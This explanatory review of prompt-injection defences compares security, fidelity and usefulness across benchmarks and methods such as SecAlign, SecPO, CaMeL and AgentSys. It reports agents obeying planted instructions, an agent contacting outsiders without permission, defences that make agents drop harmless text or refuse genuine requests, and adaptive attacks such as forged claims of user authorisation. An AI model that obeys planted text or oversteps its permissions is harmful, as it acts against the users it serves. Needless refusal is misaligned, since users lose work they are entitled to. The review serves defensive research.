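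The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent follows the planted instructions. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, so the drop in benign utility from adding a defence measures how much usefulness the agent loses in normal operation.

### Obeying, processing and ignoring

A low attack success rate can hide failures at the task the user requested. Suppose a translation program receives a letter that contains the sentence "Please send the payment today". It should translate the sentence without sending a payment. If it leaves the sentence out, most tests would count it as secure, even though its translation is wrong.

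Hermon and colleagues built a benchmark, SecFid, that detects such omissions. In one example, a model must list every university in a document where the researchers have inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the planted question answers "California". A model that processes it as data includes Stanford in the list, and a model that ignores it lists only the other universities. The benchmark has 1,168 examples, in which models list or count things, or translate or edit a text.

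Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings for security, the share of outputs that don't answer the planted question, and fidelity, the share that don't omit the planted text. None did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. Two Llama models trained with a defence called SecAlign had the highest security, 99.3%, but their fidelity was 71.0% and 73.9%. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's request over answers that follow a planted one.

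Larger models weren't consistently better. From the smallest to the largest of three Claude models, security rose from 69.3% to 85.2% while fidelity fell from 77.3% to 67.7%. The larger of two Llama models had higher fidelity but lower security than the smaller one. Reasoning before answering helped more, with high reasoning settings raising security by 12.6 points on average and lowering fidelity by only 0.9.

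The fidelity figures can mislead, however, because a model may fail at the task without ignoring the planted text. Llama 3.3 70B rarely ignored it, but often answered the question instead of doing its task:

| Model | Obeyed | Processed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 57.1% | 3.5% |
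| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 70.1% | 29.0% |

(Some outputs both obey and process the text, and others do neither, so the rows don't add up to 100%.)

SecAlign lowered fidelity but raised the share of examples that both models processed correctly by 13 to 17 points, so it made the models more useful as well as more secure on these examples. DefensiveTokens, which puts a few specially designed tokens before the prompt, achieved nearly the same security mainly by making the model ignore the text.

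SecAlign's omissions could still be serious. On editing tasks, the smaller SecAlign model left out the planted question in 53.5% of documents. Hermon and colleagues then trained it further to prefer processing planted instructions to ignoring them, and ignoring them to obeying them. Although this training included no editing tasks, the model afterward left out the question in only 16.8% of documents and obeyed it in 0.7%. Much of the lost fidelity therefore came from SecAlign's training, not from a conflict between security and fidelity.

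Agents also omit text. On 252 tasks with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never obeyed the planted text, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. These figures don't measure benign utility, because every example contains planted text. However, ordinary emails also contain questions and requests, and a model that drops the planted ones will probably drop some genuine ones.

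### When is it worth ignoring suspicious text?

Hermon and colleagues also worked out when a system should filter out a passage that might be an attack. Let α be the probability that processing the passage is unsafe, C_sec the cost of a hijacked answer and C_fid the cost of losing harmless text. Processing the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, and filtering it out has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Filtering is therefore cheaper when

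$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}}+C_{\text{sec}}}$$

The threshold for filtering a passage should depend on the task. If losing a sentence from a translation is nine times as bad as a hijacked answer, the system should filter only passages that are more than 90% likely to be unsafe. If an agent controls payments and a hijacking is 99 times as bad as a lost passage, it should filter any passage that is more than 1% likely to be unsafe.

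The formula assumes that the system can only process the passage or drop it. A model doesn't have to choose between these if it can reliably process text without obeying instructions in it, and the retrained SecAlign model came much closer to doing so.

### Training against attacks that adapt

Hermon and colleagues wrote their planted texts in advance and did not adapt them to each defence, so the security figures are probably too high. When Chen, Peng and colleagues tested SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, but an attacker who could refine the text over 800 attempts succeeded 89.1% of the time.

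The SecPO method uses adversarial training. For each training example, one language model proposes eight versions of a planted instruction in each of 30 rounds, and another judges how close each version came to working. The model being trained then learns from the strongest of the 240 versions.

SecPO also changes how training protects usefulness. SecAlign penalises the model for drifting away from the original model's responses to attacked inputs, but those are the inputs that the original model handles badly. SecPO instead aims for

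$$\pi_{\text{defended}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{attacked}})=\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where π gives the probability of each response. The defended model should respond to an attacked document as the original model responds to the same document without the attack. The developer has both versions, because training adds the attack to a clean document. Robust self-training uses a similar idea for images.

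Chen and colleagues generated the attacks while training Llama 3.1 8B, then reused them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. These are the scores without an attacker:

| Benchmark | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 84.8% | 84.6% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 81.3% | 80.8% | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% | 82.9% | 81.3% |
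| Minerva Math (mathematics) | 96.1% | 95.8% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| AlpacaEval2 (following instructions) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| SEP (following instructions) | 93.0% | 94.3% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 89.7% | 90.7% | – | – |
| AgentDyn (agent tasks) | 71.7% | 71.7% | – | – |

The changes are small and go in both directions. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so the rise from 89.7% to 90.7% represents one more completed task. AgentDyn's result is more informative because its 60 tasks require the agent to change its next action in response to what it reads. On a ninth benchmark, DTaP, the researchers measured utility only under attack, where it rose from 65.8% to 74.5%.

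SecPO made Qwen much more secure with no clear loss of usefulness. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate after 800 attempts fell from 81.3% to 8.8%. The method requires the software to tell the model which text is untrusted. Qwen also ran without step-by-step reasoning both before and after training, so the comparison leaves out any usefulness lost by switching reasoning off.

Commercial models remain vulnerable too. On DTaP, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% against Qwen with SecPO. The models ran in different agent software, so small differences between these rates mean little. The rates also don't show how much the companies' defences reduce usefulness, because there is no undefended version of either commercial model for comparison.

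### Turning down the attention to untrusted text

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) left the original model's weights unchanged and added small controls to its attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much weight each piece of earlier text receives. Each control multiplies a head's attention to untrusted text by a number between 0 and 1. If a head gives a user's request and a planted instruction equal weight, multiplying the planted instruction's weight by 0.01 leaves the request with 99% of the total. Training sets each head's control separately, so some heads can still give untrusted text substantial weight.

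Here are the scores without an attacker for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Undefended | Heads of Security | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% | 18.3% | 41.7% |
| WASP (web browsing) | 66.5% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, no worked examples | 67.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, five worked examples | 56.3% | 54.8% | 16.1% |
| GSM8K, one worked example | 93.7% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

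With Heads of Security, the agent lost nearly half its score on AgentDyn, probably because the controls suppressed harmless instructions that the task required it to follow. SecAlign raised the score, so the task itself didn't make this loss unavoidable. But an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded 82% of the time against SecAlign, compared with at most 1% against Heads of Security.

The SecAlign results also show that a defence can look harmless on one version of a test and make scores collapse on another. When the prompt contained worked examples, the model often answered one of those instead of the actual question. Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign's training data, which contained only single requests, were too narrow. SecPO's training data come from the same collection, but its agent scores show no similar collapse.

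Defences can reduce usefulness in ways that benign utility doesn't measure. A good email assistant should warn its user about a planted instruction, not just ignore it. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11.0% of planted instructions without a defence and 3.1% with Heads of Security. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that SecAlign lowered the share that Llama 3.3 70B flagged from 89.8% to 54.6%.

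The effect on usefulness also depends on the starting model. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on explanations of their own mistakes under attack. After training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 36 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, up from 27, while Qwen3-8B completed 50, down from 59. Attack success fell to about 1% for both. The training data also showed how to complete tasks with tools, which may have helped the weaker model more.

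### Filtering the text or fixing the plan

Other defences leave the model unchanged and filter the text that reaches it. Input classifiers such as PIGuard block text that shows signs of an attack. ATrust (Zhang and Lu, 2026) filters for relevance instead. It uses a small language model to split each text into passages and keep only those the task needs, judging by the user's request and the passages already accepted. It should keep a verification code that the agent needs and discard an irrelevant newsletter, whether or not the newsletter contains an attack.

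CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. One language model plans the task from the user's request alone. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and it can return only structured information that software checks against security rules. If the plan is to find an address in some notes and send a document to it, a planted instruction might corrupt the address but can't add a step.

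Zhang and Lu measured the benign utility of all three defences. Each cell gives the score on AgentDojo, then on AgentDyn:

| Model | No defence | ATrust | PIGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6%, 45.0% | 61.0%, 43.3% | 42.8%, 16.7% | 32.2%, 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9%, 53.3% | 79.1%, 63.3% | 49.3%, 10.0% | 33.9%, 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7%, 35.0% | 66.3%, 40.0% | 43.6%, 8.3% | 36.7%, 0% |
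| Qwen3-Coder | 73.0%, 18.3% | 71.8%, 53.3% | 43.0%, 6.7% | 52.0%, 0% |

ATrust raised the score in four of these eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four, by at most 5.6 points. Some of the gains probably reflect a weak starting point, since just repeating the user's request to GPT-4o raised its AgentDojo score to 88.8%, well above its score with ATrust. The models are also fairly old, so the results may not hold for current ones. With ATrust on GPT-4o mini, ordinary attacks in AgentDyn succeeded 3.6% of the time, but attacks that also claimed to be trustworthy succeeded 12.1% of the time.

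The classifier PIGuard blocked so much harmless text that the agents failed most of their tasks on AgentDyn. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. PIGuard lowered benign utility from 63.5% to 43.3%, and another classifier, ProtectAI, to 40.6%.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, reported a much smaller loss than the table shows. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Wen and colleagues measured a fall from 63.5% to 30.0% with CaMeL, close to Zhang and Lu's result for the same model. Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. The lower figures also come from researchers presenting rival defences, who had less reason to optimise CaMeL's performance.

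The zeros on AgentDyn fit the design, since a plan made in advance can't include steps that the agent learns about only by reading. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks don't reveal this problem because the user's request already specifies the whole task. They built a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads, such as following a configuration file. None of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, high utility and speed.

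AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues built, is less rigid. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the information it needs back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary agent reads the result and returns only those items, so the rest of the text never reaches the main agent. If the temporary agent tries to take an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, a separate model checks that action against the user's request. Benign utility with GPT-4o mini was 64.4%, slightly above the undefended 63.5%, and attack success fell from 30.7% to 0.8%. When the researchers replaced that check with cleaning every text, benign utility fell to 50.9%, because cleaning can also remove information that the task needs.

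*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a form of security under a stricter rule for agents that make a plan and then carry it out. As soon as such an agent reads untrusted text, it permanently loses access to every tool a planted instruction could misuse. The proof assumes that each planted instruction asks for a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The rule would also stop an agent from replying to a customer's email after reading it, if an attacker could misuse the reply tool.

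Some defences also need more computation. In Wang and colleagues' survey, defences that monitor an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. ATrust increased the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, by 9% to 16%. Repeating the user's request more than doubled token use on AgentDyn. The PIGuard classifier hardly changed token use, so its main drawback is that it makes the agent fail some tasks.

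### Can anyone prove that some loss is unavoidable?

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit for programs that rewrite a prompt before a language model sees it. They give each prompt a score for how badly the model would behave, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. The theorem assumes that prompts form one connected space containing both safe and unsafe prompts. A rewriting program then can't meet all of these conditions:

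- Similar prompts always get similar rewrites.
- Safe prompts stay unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

Suppose the prompts lie on a line, their scores rise steadily from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The program leaves every prompt scoring below 0.5 unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt scoring exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

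The unavoidable failure can be tiny, though. In this example, a program could leave prompts unchanged up to a score of 0.49 and replace all the others with the prompt at 0.49. Every result would then be safe, and the program would alter only the few safe prompts between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues also proved that a larger unsafe region remains in some cases, but only if the score rises steeply enough in some direction. Their theorems don't cover classifiers that block a prompt outright or changes to the model's training or the agent's design, so they don't limit SecPO, Heads of Security or CaMeL.

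Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies to any agent. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. If the agent can't check whether this is true or an attacker made it up, it has the same information in both cases and must pay with the same probability q. It then pays a share q of the forged requests and refuses a share 1 − q of the genuine ones, so an agent that pays 30% of forged refunds also refuses 70% of genuine ones.

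Robustness makes the agent less useful here, because the agent refuses genuine requests even when nobody is attacking. This is similar to the problem of overlapping classes. But the proof doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in a record that the attacker can't change, it can tell the two situations apart, just as a robot can with a trusted second sensor.

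An agent often can't tell from the text alone what it should do. Hermon and colleagues give the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore all the other reviews and call the product terrible. A translation program should translate that sentence, while a program that summarises the reviews shouldn't obey it. A filter that doesn't know the task can't treat the sentence correctly in both cases.

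Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two input classifiers on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the user or the organisation had already authorised the assistant to act. The classifiers did about as well as chance at telling the two versions apart. A better classifier could detect such claims, but verifying them would still require other information.

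More context can improve security without making agents less useful. The same researchers told agents which kinds of request they could carry out for a colleague, then had the colleague ask for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had seen no earlier requests, but 7.0% after a series of permitted ones. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. The agents still carried out at least 93% of permitted requests. In another test, GPT-5.4 contacted outsiders without permission in 34% of cases. When explicitly told to get approval first, it stopped doing this and still completed nearly all its permitted tasks.

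Attackers can falsify context too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed emails had fooled it less than 1% of the time, but an attacker who could revise the emails succeeded in 96.7% of cases, mostly by making the agent mistake the attacker's words for the user's. Reliable records of who wrote each message would help prevent this confusion. The agent could also check with the user, but each question reduces the work it saves.
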